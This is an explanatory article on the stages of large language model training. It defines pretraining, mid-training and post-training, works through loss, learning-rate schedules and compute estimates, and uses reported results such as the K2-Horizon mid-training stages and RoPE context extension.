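# Mid-training and post-training of large language models, and how they speed up model iteration

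## How a language model is trained, from random weights to release

Mid-training and post-training are the stages that follow pretraining when a developer builds a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, a model whose internal numbers start out random learns to predict text from a very large collection. Mid-training continues the same task on selected text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, or an agent that carries out tasks with tools. A developer can repeat the later stages on an existing model to release an improved version without a new pretraining run.

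### Tokens, weights and next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a short word, a piece of a long one or a punctuation mark. A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can handle. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, five of which have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The K2 Team published its data, settings and training logs for these models, which few developers do.

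Given any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The model computes the probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Some of the numbers in that chain represent the text, and the rest are the model's weights, or parameters, which training adjusts. The K2-Horizon models have between 1 billion and 379 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion.

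Next-token prediction needs no human labels because each token in a document is the correct answer for the prediction made from the tokens before it. A passage of 8,000 tokens therefore yields about 8,000 predictions to score. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, the researcher Nathan Lambert says that pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much text as they use.

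### Pretraining loss

Training needs a single number for how wrong the predictions are. That number is the loss, the model's average surprise at each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every other token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

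loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that occurred. Suppose there are two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The surprises are −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 and −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39, and the loss is their average, about 1.04. If the model had given 0.5 to both, the loss would be 0.69. The loss would be zero only if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, which it can't do on ordinary text because more than one continuation is usually possible. A model that spread its probability evenly over 250,624 tokens would have a loss of about 12.4.

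Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it expresses the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 1.04 is a perplexity of about 2.83, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among 2.83 tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, treats the two measures as equivalent and describes pretraining as the training of a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. In the example, an ideal code spends one bit on the token of probability 0.5 and two bits on the token of probability 0.25. The text therefore takes an average of 1.5 bits per token, which is the loss of 1.04 expressed in bits. A model with a lower loss could store the same text in less space.

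When researchers compare models by pretraining loss, they measure it on text that was not in the training data, since a model can score well on a passage it has memorised. They also need to use the same text and the same unit for every model. If one model's vocabulary splits a document into 250 tokens and another's splits it into 300, and both have a total loss of 300, their losses per token will be 1.2 and 1.0, although neither predicts the document better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead avoids this problem.

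Pretraining loss is measured before post-training, so later improvements to the assistant built on the model do not change it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later.

### Gradient descent and the learning rate

With random weights the predictions are worthless. Gradient descent improves them in many small steps. In each step the software computes the loss on a batch of text. It then works backwards through the arithmetic to find, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved slightly. These slopes together make up the gradient. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

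new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If the slope at some weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02, and that change alone should lower the loss by about 0.04. In a real run, each step changes billions of weights at once. The K2 Team trained its 32-billion-parameter model for 1.1 million steps with batches of 19.9 million tokens, for a total of 21.9 trillion tokens. Developers rarely use this plain rule. The K2 models and many others use AdamW, a refinement that adjusts the size of each weight's step based on its recent slopes and also pulls weights slightly towards zero.

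The learning rate sets the size of the steps. If it is too high, the weights overshoot and the loss can jump, while a rate that is too low wastes computation. In small trial runs, the K2 Team found that the best learning rate was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large needs about half the rate.

The learning rate also changes during a run. During warm-up, it rises from almost zero to its peak, because large steps are risky while the weights are still close to random. Later, during decay, it falls so that the weights can settle instead of jumping around a good solution. The 32-billion-parameter K2 model warmed up over 3,000 steps to a peak of 0.00015 and held that rate to the end of pretraining. In mid-training, the rate returned to its peak and then decayed linearly to a tenth of it. The smallest K2 model followed an older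 pattern, in which the rate already falls during pretraining, along a cosine curve.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps so that it could return to an earlier state after a hardware failure or a sudden rise in the loss. The team also began mid-training of the 32-billion-parameter model from the average of six late checkpoints. Averaging checkpoints has an effect similar to decaying the learning rate. The original developer can start a new round of training from any checkpoint, and so can anyone else with enough hardware if the weights are public. The Allen Institute for AI released the checkpoints and data from every stage of *Olmo 3* (2025) for this kind of research.

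### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Researchers count these in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, and estimate them with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, which is two operations. Working backwards to find the slopes takes about twice as many, so four more. For the 32-billion-parameter K2 model, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, the pretraining sum is

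6 × 32.2 billion × 21.92 trillion ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The K2 Team trained on Nvidia H200 chips, each with a rated peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. One chip running nonstop at that peak would take more than 130 years to do the same training.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a small routing component selects a few parts of the network for each token. For these models the rule counts only the active parameters, so total parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. The K2 Team's mixture model has 36 billion parameters but activates about 4.7 billion per token. It was pretrained on the same 21.92 trillion tokens as the team's 32-billion-parameter model, which comes to roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a seventh of the other model's figure. It nearly matched that model on benchmarks.

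The rule is an approximation even for pretraining. It leaves out the extra computation needed to relate tokens to one another in very long texts, and it needs adjusting for reinforcement learning, where the model must first generate the text it learns from.

### From base model to release

A base model is a model before post-training. It continues text, which does not always answer the question. Lambert prompts two models with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, the same base model after post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

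The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi LLM-Core, 2026) describes every stage of training a model, from random weights to release. Pretraining on 22 trillion tokens gave the model its general command of language and much of its knowledge. Mid-training on another 4 trillion, with more code and about 5% synthetic reasoning text, was meant to strengthen programming and logical reasoning. Training on a further 1 trillion extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, then taught it to respond to requests. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts, produced specialist models that were stronger in particular domains. Distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs or token probabilities of teacher models, combined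 the specialists' skills in a single model. Xiaomi uses the name "Base" for the model after all 27 trillion tokens, including mid-training, but some developers use the name for a model at a different stage.

Many developers also use preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to produce responses that people or a judging model prefer than ones they reject. The order of these stages varies. For its largest model, the K2 Team did reinforcement learning first and supervised fine-tuning last, to repair weaknesses it had found in testing, such as difficulty with unfamiliar formats for using tools. Before release, developers usually make the model cheaper to run and test it for safety.

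They also test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and a model's score is the share it fixes. MiMo-V2-Flash scored 73.4%. A benchmark score measures completed tasks, whereas the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. The two tend to improve together, but post-training can raise a benchmark score substantially without changing the base model's pretraining loss. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. This is a useful simplification, but it leaves open how much new ability post-training can add.

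### How recipes changed between 2022 and 2026

Next-token prediction is still the core of pretraining, but post-training has changed a great deal. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the early standard, was first fine-tuned with supervision on about 10,000 examples, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI then trained a separate reward model on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts, and used its scores for reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. By 2024 the recipes had more stages and far more data. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert helped to develop, used about a million examples for fine-tuning and about a million preference pairs. It ended with a small run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on about 10,000 prompts. In this method, an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer, provides the score. With DeepSeek-R1,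 in January 2025, this kind of training became the main part of post-training. After a short supervised start, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the gains levelled off, then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected samples and finished with more reinforcement learning.

In 2026, developers split the single sequence of training stages into branches. Xiaomi trained separate specialist models and distilled them into one, and DeepSeek-AI did the same for DeepSeek-V4, with specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. Lambert counts more than ten specialists behind DeepSeek-V4 and nine behind Kimi K3, another Chinese model. In a talk that November, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) listed the latest GPT models among those that use the method, and judged that recipes had changed more in the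 past year than in the three years before that. For its largest model, the K2 Team instead trained five specialists and combined their weights directly. The calculation took a few minutes and kept most of what each specialist had gained.

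## What separates pretraining, mid-training and post-training

Developers roughly agree on what comes first and last in training a language model, but much less on where one stage ends and the next begins. A survey can therefore label a run mid-training when its developer calls it pretraining. The disagreement comes partly from the history of the terms.

### Where the words came from

"Pretraining" is the oldest of the three terms. In the LessWrong discussion *when and why did training become pretraining*, a contributor traces it to language researchers of about 2017, who used it for general training before a model specialised in a single task such as parsing. The 2018 papers that introduced GPT and BERT, Google's model for analysing text, both used the word in their titles. Researchers in other parts of machine learning mostly said "training".

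The meaning of "post-training" has changed. *BERT Post-Training for Review Reading Comprehension and Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (2019) used the term for a step between pretraining and fine-tuning, which continued BERT's original prediction tasks on the text of reviews and mixed in questions from a reading-comprehension dataset. Most of that would now count as continued pretraining. Lambert says the present term originated at OpenAI and that its first prominent public use came with the release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI credited a "post-training alignment process" with making that model more factual and better behaved.

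The term "mid-training" has at least two origins. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (Sellam, Pu and colleagues, 2020) used it for a stage in building BLEURT, a program that grades machine translations. The program started from BERT, and in mid-training it learned to predict automatic similarity scores for millions of altered sentence pairs, with no next-token prediction. It was then trained on human ratings.

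The current use of "mid-training" seems to come from OpenAI. *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (April 2024) described "domain-specific mid-training" of a model for Harvey, a maker of legal software, with the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data. The announcement did not define the term, and a reader on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Blog post of April2024*, asked whether it meant one round of fine-tuning on top of another. The announcement also presented Harvey's model as an example of training "from scratch", although 10 billion tokens is less than a thousandth of a large pretraining corpus. This makes it unclear whether OpenAI started with random weights or an existing model.

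*OctoThinker* (2025) says the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, which is a few months too late. An undated OpenAI advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Mid-training* helps explain the confusion, because it shows that OpenAI also used the word as the name of a team. The advertisement describes the team's activities as "classically associated with both pre-training and post-training" and credits the team with major contributions to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

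### Two surveys from October 2025

In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that developers were using "mid-training" to mean quite different things. Microsoft used it for a phase of phi-3.5's training that added languages and long documents. The developers of Yi-Lightning, a Chinese model, used it for a transition with controlled shifts in the data mixture, and the OLMo 2 developers used it for combining a falling learning rate with a new data mixture.

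Tu and colleagues define mid-training as a stage between pretraining and post-training that keeps the next-token objective but uses a curated blend of data. They say mid-training retains some of the general pretraining data and continues from the earlier learning rate, while continued pretraining adds specialist data and does neither. They group work in the field by what developers want to improve: general ability, knowledge and reasoning, task execution (following instructions, coding, acting as an agent), and the range of languages and text lengths.

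*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines mid-training broadly, as a series of "annealing-style" phases, where annealing means gradually lowering the learning rate. It sorts mid-training by whether developers change the data, the learning rate or the context length. Alibaba describes three stages of pretraining for its Qwen3 models: 30 trillion tokens of broad text, 5 trillion of higher quality, and hundreds of billions for long contexts. The paper counts the second and third stages as mid-training. It also includes the 7.5 trillion tokens that the Chinese company MiniMax used to turn an existing model, MiniMax-Text-01, into MiniMax-M1.

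Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, would probably call the MiniMax run continued pretraining. He reserves "midtraining" for a stage planned as part of the original pipeline, and "continued pretraining" for further training of an existing model, often someone else's. But he calls the boundary blurry, because the computation is nearly the same in both.

### Order and objective

The simplest criterion is order. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term lacks a standard definition and settles on any intermediate phase between training stages. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) expresses the same idea as a nested formula:

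final model = M_post[M_mid[M_pre[M_rand]]]

Here M_rand is the model with random weights, and each bracket is a stage applied to the result of the one inside it. Anyone with a training log can check the order of the phases, but deciding which phases belong in which bracket requires a second criterion, because the formula doesn't specify it.

The training objective looks like a good candidate. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, the loss in all the prediction-based stages has the form

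loss = −Σ mₜ ln p(xₜ | earlier tokens) / Σ mₜ

where mₜ is 1 if token t counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't. In pretraining, normally every token counts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers usually set mₜ to 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, so a conversation with a 100-token prompt and a 300-token response gives 300 scored predictions instead of 400. That is the whole difference in the formula. Reinforcement learning departs from it much further, since there the model learns from its own scored attempts.

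The training objective clearly distinguishes reinforcement learning from the other kinds of training, but it distinguishes supervised fine-tuning only slightly. It doesn't distinguish pretraining from mid-training, because both use the same loss on different text.

### Data and learning rate

The kind of data does not clearly separate the stages. Instruction data was once specific to post-training, but developers now use it in every stage. The pretraining data that the K2 Team released with *K2-Horizon* includes 159 gigabytes of instruction-following and similar text, a little under 1% of the total. For Pangu Pro MoE, Huawei's developers raised the share of instruction-style data to 20% in the last phase of what they call pretraining. Developers also reuse mid-training data in post-training. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, 10.3 billion tokens, a quarter of the supervised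 fine-tuning data, come from the last phase of K2-Horizon's mid-training data. The developers replayed them to protect the model's existing general abilities.

Researchers have not settled which stage is best for adding instruction data. Mo and colleagues report that the developers of MiniCPM, a small Chinese model, got better results by adding it during mid-training than by saving it for fine-tuning. DeepSeek reported that adding 5 million instruction samples late in pretraining gave gains comparable to those from supervised fine-tuning. If the same examples work about as well in either place, their presence is weak evidence of which stage a model is in.

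Long reasoning traces, in which a model solves a problem step by step, cause the same difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's training began with supervised fine-tuning on such traces, a step commonly called "cold-start SFT". Lambert calls it "reasoning SFT/mid-training" in the talk. The Pangu developers included long and short reasoning traces in a 3-trillion-token phase that they call pretraining.

A change in the data mixture doesn't clearly mark a new stage either. After training its largest model on 7 trillion tokens, the K2 Team switched to a mixture with more web text, discarded the optimiser's record of recent gradients, warmed the learning rate up again and trained on another 8 trillion tokens. The team calls both halves pretraining, which is reasonable because the second mixture was still very broad.

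A falling learning rate shows that a training stage is ending, but not which one. *ReMiT* (2026) associates mid-training with better data and faster learning-rate decay, and treats "annealing" as another name for mid-training. Decay is common in mid-training, but when LLM-jp (2025), a Japanese research project, ran experiments on models of 1.3 and 7.7 billion parameters, it tried both a linear decay to zero and a constant rate, and called both mid-training. Decay also occurs in other stages. The smallest K2-Horizon model's learning rate fell during pretraining, and the largest model's fell at the end of supervised fine-tuning.

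### Compute and purpose

*OctoThinker* defines mid-training partly by size, as a stage that needs less compute and data than pretraining but more than post-training. The largest K2-Horizon model follows this order, with 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, about 1.9 trillion of mid-training and 330 billion of supervised fine-tuning. But no fixed token count could separate the stages across all models, because this model's mid-training is nearly twice as long as MiniCPM's entire pretraining (1 trillion tokens), and its fine-tuning is more than 16 times as long as MiniCPM's mid-training (20 billion). Published sizes can also be unreliable. Mo and colleagues give the annealing phase of Meta's Llama 3 405B as 40 million tokens in their text and 40 billion in a table.

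Even the ranking of the stages by compute changes once reinforcement learning grows large. Lambert's talk reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining falls from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections, but they would have to be very wrong for post-training to rank third again.

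The last way to separate the stages is by purpose. OpenAI's advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* describes that team's work as improving pretrained models for use in its products, the final step before deployment. *OctoThinker* lists the goals of mid-training as new domains and languages, longer contexts, better and more synthetic data, and preparation for post-training. These descriptions explain why the stages exist, but they overlap. Tu and colleagues list coding, agent work and instruction following as mid-training goals, and most post-training has the same goals. Purpose is also hard for outsiders to check, since two developers could make an identical run for different reasons.

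### Reinforcement learning in the middle

The hardest case is a method that combines the objectives. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, have a model reason about the next token before predicting it. Their software first measures how uncertain the model is about each token in a text and selects some of them for reinforcement learning, easier ones early in training and harder ones later. For each selected token, the model makes eight attempts, writing out some reasoning and then naming the token. An attempt earns a reward for an exact match and another for keeping the reasoning close to a target length. Training then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. All the other tokens get ordinary next-token prediction, and the two parts add up to one loss:

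total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + 0.1 × next-token loss

Removing the small second term, the next-token term, made predictions much less accurate. With the full method, a model based on Qwen3-14B predicted 59.1% of the test tokens correctly, averaged over three levels of difficulty, compared with 42.4% without that term. After a further round of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the fully trained model scored 64.3%, against 54.2% for a Qwen3-14B that had gone straight to that round. The test sets were small, with 200 items for token prediction and 600 for mathematics.

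This stage seems closer to post-training than to mid-training. Tian and colleagues define it as reinforcement learning on large-scale, unlabelled pretraining data, but they trained on 4,051 items from a set of competition mathematics problems. They reclassify an earlier method, Reinforcement Pre-Training, as mid-training because its starting model could already follow instructions and reason. So could their own starting models, Qwen3-14B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which had both already gone through post-training. The stage's position, amount of data and main objective all fit post-training, and only its prediction task and its aim of preparing for a later stage fit mid-training.

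### A working definition

No single criterion fits all these cases, but the order of the stages and their training objectives together come close, and the breadth of the data separates pretraining from mid-training. In what follows, pretraining starts from random weights and lasts as long as the model trains on a broad mixture of text, even if the developer adjusts the mixture along the way. Mid-training begins when the developer moves the model to selected data, as a planned part of the same pipeline, and continues while next-token prediction remains the main objective. The learning rate usually falls during this stage, but it doesn't have to. Post-training begins with the first stage devoted to example responses, preferences or scored attempts, and includes the later stages that build on it. Training a finished model further on next-token prediction is continued pretraining.

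| Training run | Name in use | Name under this definition |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, further training on reviews (2019) | Post-training | Continued pretraining |
| Largest K2-Horizon model, 8 trillion tokens on a revised mixture | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| Qwen3, 5 trillion higher-quality tokens | Pretraining (its developers); mid-training (Mo and colleagues) | Mid-training |
| MiniMax-M1, 7.5 trillion added tokens | Mid-training (Mo and colleagues) | Continued pretraining |
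| DeepSeek-R1, opening step on reasoning traces | SFT; "reasoning SFT/mid-training" (Lambert) | Post-training |
| Largest K2-Horizon model, 330 billion tokens after reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning | Post-training |
| Reasoning before each selected token (Tian and colleagues) | Mid-training | Post-training |

The distinction between mid-training and post-training is fairly clear, because a developer can check which tokens the loss included and whether anything scored the model's attempts. Pretraining and mid-training differ by degree, with no agreed point at which a data mixture becomes "selected". Qwen3's 5 trillion tokens, for example, could reasonably be considered part of pretraining.

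### What "new base model" can mean

This looser border matters most when a company announces a new base model. Suppose Xiaomi went back to the end of MiMo-V2-Flash's pretraining, at 22 trillion tokens, and repeated only the 5 trillion tokens of training that followed to produce its "Base" model, this time with fresher data. The result would have new weights and probably newer knowledge, and Xiaomi could just as reasonably call it a new base model, but it would have taken less than a fifth of the tokens of a full run. An observer who assumed a full pretraining run would overestimate the training compute about fivefold, leaving aside the extra compute needed for long texts.

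Comparisons of pretraining loss have the same weakness. Mid-training on a large amount of code can lower a model's loss on code, so a reported improvement may come from better pretraining or only from a different final data mixture, depending on which checkpoint the developer measured. The SemiAnalysis shares are similarly uncertain because Lambert's summary of them has no separate figure for mid-training. A laboratory could change its apparent balance between stages by relabelling a few trillion tokens, without using its chips any differently.

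Researchers run into the problem when they apply reinforcement learning "directly to a base model" to find out what the model can learn from that alone. If the base model has been through mid-training, it may already have been trained on many worked solutions. The K2 Team's base model had also been trained on agent transcripts in the same chat format that the finished assistant uses.

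## Mid-training on selected data

In mid-training, developers usually start lowering the learning rate, which has stayed high through pretraining, and at about the same time shift the data from general web text towards mathematics, code, worked reasoning and long documents. Good data is scarce, so they try to use it when it has the most effect. Experiments support combining the two changes, but a model learns little from data introduced when the learning rate is already very low.

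### Why the loss drops when the learning rate falls

The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule warms the learning rate up, holds it constant and lowers it only at the end. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) shows that the loss falls much faster as soon as the decay begins. With the older cosine schedule, which lowers the rate throughout the run, improvement slows towards the end.

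*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) explains the sudden drop by comparing the loss to a landscape, where the weights are a position on the ground and the loss is the height. The ground forms a valley with steep sides and a river that descends gently along the bottom. At a high learning rate, random differences between batches throw the weights from one side of the valley to the other, but the large steps also carry them quickly downstream. When the rate falls, the weights settle near the river, and the loss drops to reflect how far downstream they have travelled. The paper proves this for an idealised valley, which a real model's loss may only resemble.

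If this is right, the decay mostly reveals progress that the model has already made, and the choice of schedule should matter little by itself. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model of 1.9 billion parameters, tests this on a much smaller model. The developers trained the smaller model on 1 trillion tokens with each of three schedules and reached nearly the same loss every time. They then compared cosine and WSD runs with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. WSD with curated data had the best average benchmark score, 38.10. Adding curated data made the cosine run slightly worse, and the developers suspect that its learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt.

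### Where the best data belongs

Data seen late in training keeps more of its influence because less training follows it, which favours putting the best data last. But as the learning rate falls, each token changes the weights less.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, analyse the first effect in a simplified model, a linear regression in which poor data has noisier labels. Up to constant factors, the avoidable loss at the end of training is

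T^(−s) + η ∫ K(T − τ) × noise(τ) / batch size(τ) dτ

The first term is what the model has not yet learned after training time T, and a smaller s means a harder problem. The second term adds up the noise from every earlier time τ, multiplied by the learning rate η. The weight K shrinks as the noise gets older. In one simulated case, K(t) = (t + 1)^(−1.5), so noise from 3 units of time before the end counts an eighth as much as noise at the end, and noise from 99 units before counts a thousandth as much. Clean data therefore helps most near the end of training.

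The evidence for the second effect comes from real language models. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* identifies the falling learning rate as a key reason why sorting data from worst to best has helped so little. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested the finished model on its own training batches, in their original order, to see which it had retained best. With a learning rate that drops in steps, the best-retained batches could come well before the end of training. The researchers then retrained the model several times, placing the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run each time. The data helped most where the retention test had shown the lowest loss. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found a similar pattern when the rate falls linearly to zero, with the lowest loss on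 batches slightly before the final phase.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) examines the two effects together in more than 250 runs. The main model, with 630 million parameters, was pretrained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then trained on another 21 billion tokens, including a fixed amount of mathematics. If mathematics made up 10% of this second stage, for example, it could be all of the data in the last tenth or half of the data in the last fifth. Mixing the mathematics with other data gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the stage, but unmixed mathematics at the very end did better when the rate stayed constant.

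The learning rate schedule helps explain the reversal. A learning rate that falls linearly to zero averages 5% of its starting value over the last tenth of a stage and 10% over the last fifth, so starting the mathematics data earlier doubles its average step size. With a constant rate, the earlier start has no such advantage, and starting later gives better results.

In all 19 comparisons of when to start the learning rate decay, the best schedule kept the rate at its peak after mathematics data was added and lowered it only over the last 10% to 40% of training on that data. This is good evidence that selected data works best late in training at a high learning rate, followed by a short decay to remove noise. However, the models were small, and the researchers chose the schedules by their loss on the selected data.

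Zhu and colleagues reach a similar result by changing the batch size, since larger batches average out noise much as a lower learning rate does. They cut the batch size when training switches to the better data, hold it there, and raise it again at the end. On a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model mid-trained on 108 billion tokens, this schedule scored an average of 1.70 points higher than WSD and 2.98 higher than cosine decay across 14 benchmarks.

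Decay may also make later fine-tuning less effective. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if their learning rate had never decayed. The researchers found that decay leaves a model in a sharper minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more, and that this makes the model less adaptable. A team that picks its schedule by the loss before post-training could therefore end up with a worse model after post-training.

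### K2-Horizon, step by step

*K2-Horizon* describes this process at full scale. The K2 Team finished pretraining its largest model with the learning rate still at its peak of 0.00014, then averaged four checkpoints, taken 1,500 steps apart, weight by weight. For example, a weight with the values 0.90, 1.10, 0.96 and 1.04 in the four checkpoints would begin mid-training at 1.00. In the valley picture, the checkpoints lie on different sides of the river and their average lies closer to it, which would explain why averaging has much the same effect as decaying the learning rate.

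Mid-training then had four stages. In the first, the learning rate rose over 1,250 steps to its previous peak, then fell linearly to a tenth of that peak. This stage used 1.09 trillion of the 1.91 trillion tokens. The team kept the rate at that level for the other three stages, apart from short warm-ups, so that training would remain stable as the context window grew. The data included long documents, reasoning, code, instructions and transcripts of agents at work.

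| Stage | Context window (tokens) | Training tokens | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 1.09 trillion | 89.1 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| 2 | 128,000 | 0.50 trillion | 89.1 | 78.0 | 89.2 |
| 3 | 512,000 | 0.12 trillion | 89.3 | 78.1 | 91.9 |
| 4 | 512,000 | 0.20 trillion | 89.5 | 84.9 | 92.5 |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. After the first stage, scores rose by 14 points on GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions, and by 11 points on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The table can't show what caused this, since both the data and the context length could change between stages.

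This schedule differs from the one that did best in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*. The K2 Team started decaying the learning rate almost as soon as they introduced the new data, and the model saw more than 800 billion tokens of selected data at a tenth of the peak learning rate. Starting the decay later might have made better use of that data, but no one has published a comparison of earlier and later decay at this size, and the small experiments didn't extend the context window during training.

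Scores from a single mid-training checkpoint can also mislead a team about the quality of its data. About a third of the way through the first stage, the K2 model with 3.7 billion parameters lost about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its training loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next test.

### Extending the context window

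The K2 models were pretrained only on passages of 8,192 tokens. To use longer passages, they needed training on longer text and a way to represent the greater distances between tokens.

Like many current models, they represent position with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. When the model relates two tokens, it compares lists of numbers computed from each. RoPE groups these numbers into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The comparison then depends on the difference between two tokens' angles, and so on the distance between them. Each pair turns at its own speed:

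angle per token = base^(−2i/d) radians

Here i is the number of the pair, counting from 0, and d is how many numbers RoPE rotates, which is 64 for the largest K2 model. The first pair turns by one radian per token, which is enough to distinguish neighbouring tokens, while the last pair turns extremely slowly.

The K2 Team used a base of 500,000 in pretraining, which makes the slowest pair turn by about 1.4 degrees over 8,192 tokens. With that base, the pair would turn by about 90 degrees over the final window of 524,288 tokens, producing angles that never occurred in pretraining. The team raised the base to 1 million in the first stage of mid-training and 10 million in the second. With a base of 10 million, the slowest pair turns by only about 5 degrees over the whole window. The team says it raised the base because a larger one keeps positions distinguishable over longer distances.

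On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, the largest model scored 90.7 at 128,000 tokens after the third stage. At 4,000 tokens it scored 98.4 after both the first and third stages, so extending the window from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens did not lower its score on inputs of that length. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.9 at 128,000 tokens. The longest inputs in these results are only a quarter of the length of the final window.

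The training data for this step needs both long and short documents. Developers can pack many short documents into a long sequence, but if the documents are unrelated, the model learns little about using distant text. Using only long documents makes the data less varied, because most ordinary text is short. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested training without long sequences in *PRISM*, an IBM study. They trained Granite-3.3, an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and code in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. Its RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell from 59.1 to 6.5, although it still did well at 8,000.

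The researchers then tried to repair the damage with 1,000 steps of training on long sequences, for which they removed short samples and added code with long reasoning. This brought the score back to 38.4, or to 42.2 when they first averaged the weights, with 15% from the original model and 85% from the mid-trained one. Without averaging, this training also raised the model's average on coding tests from 10.7 to 25.5 but lowered its mathematics score from 45.0 to 42.6.

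### Choosing data with short runs

A constant learning rate reduces the compute needed to compare data mixtures. A team can save one checkpoint from the constant phase and start several short decay runs from it, each with a different mixture. Suppose pretraining takes 10 trillion tokens and a decay run takes 50 billion. Testing 20 mixtures this way adds 1 trillion tokens, whereas 20 full runs would need more than 200 trillion.

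*Index SLM Technical Report* describes one such pair. Both runs lasted 50,000 steps and used natural text with extra books, papers and encyclopedias, but instructions made up 7% of the data in one of them. That run scored higher on MMLU (51.2 versus 43.8) and GSM8K (28.9 versus 12.8). However, it lost more than 5 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Gains like these may partly reflect practice with benchmark-like questions, which is why Index's developers released both versions.

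Short runs from the real model's checkpoint also avoid the risk of choosing a data mixture that works best in small trial models but not at full size. When the K2 Team compared three pretraining mixtures, it projected that the best one in runs with 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst at 32 billion. Small models gained quickly from mathematics and instruction-style data, while larger ones had more to gain from web text.

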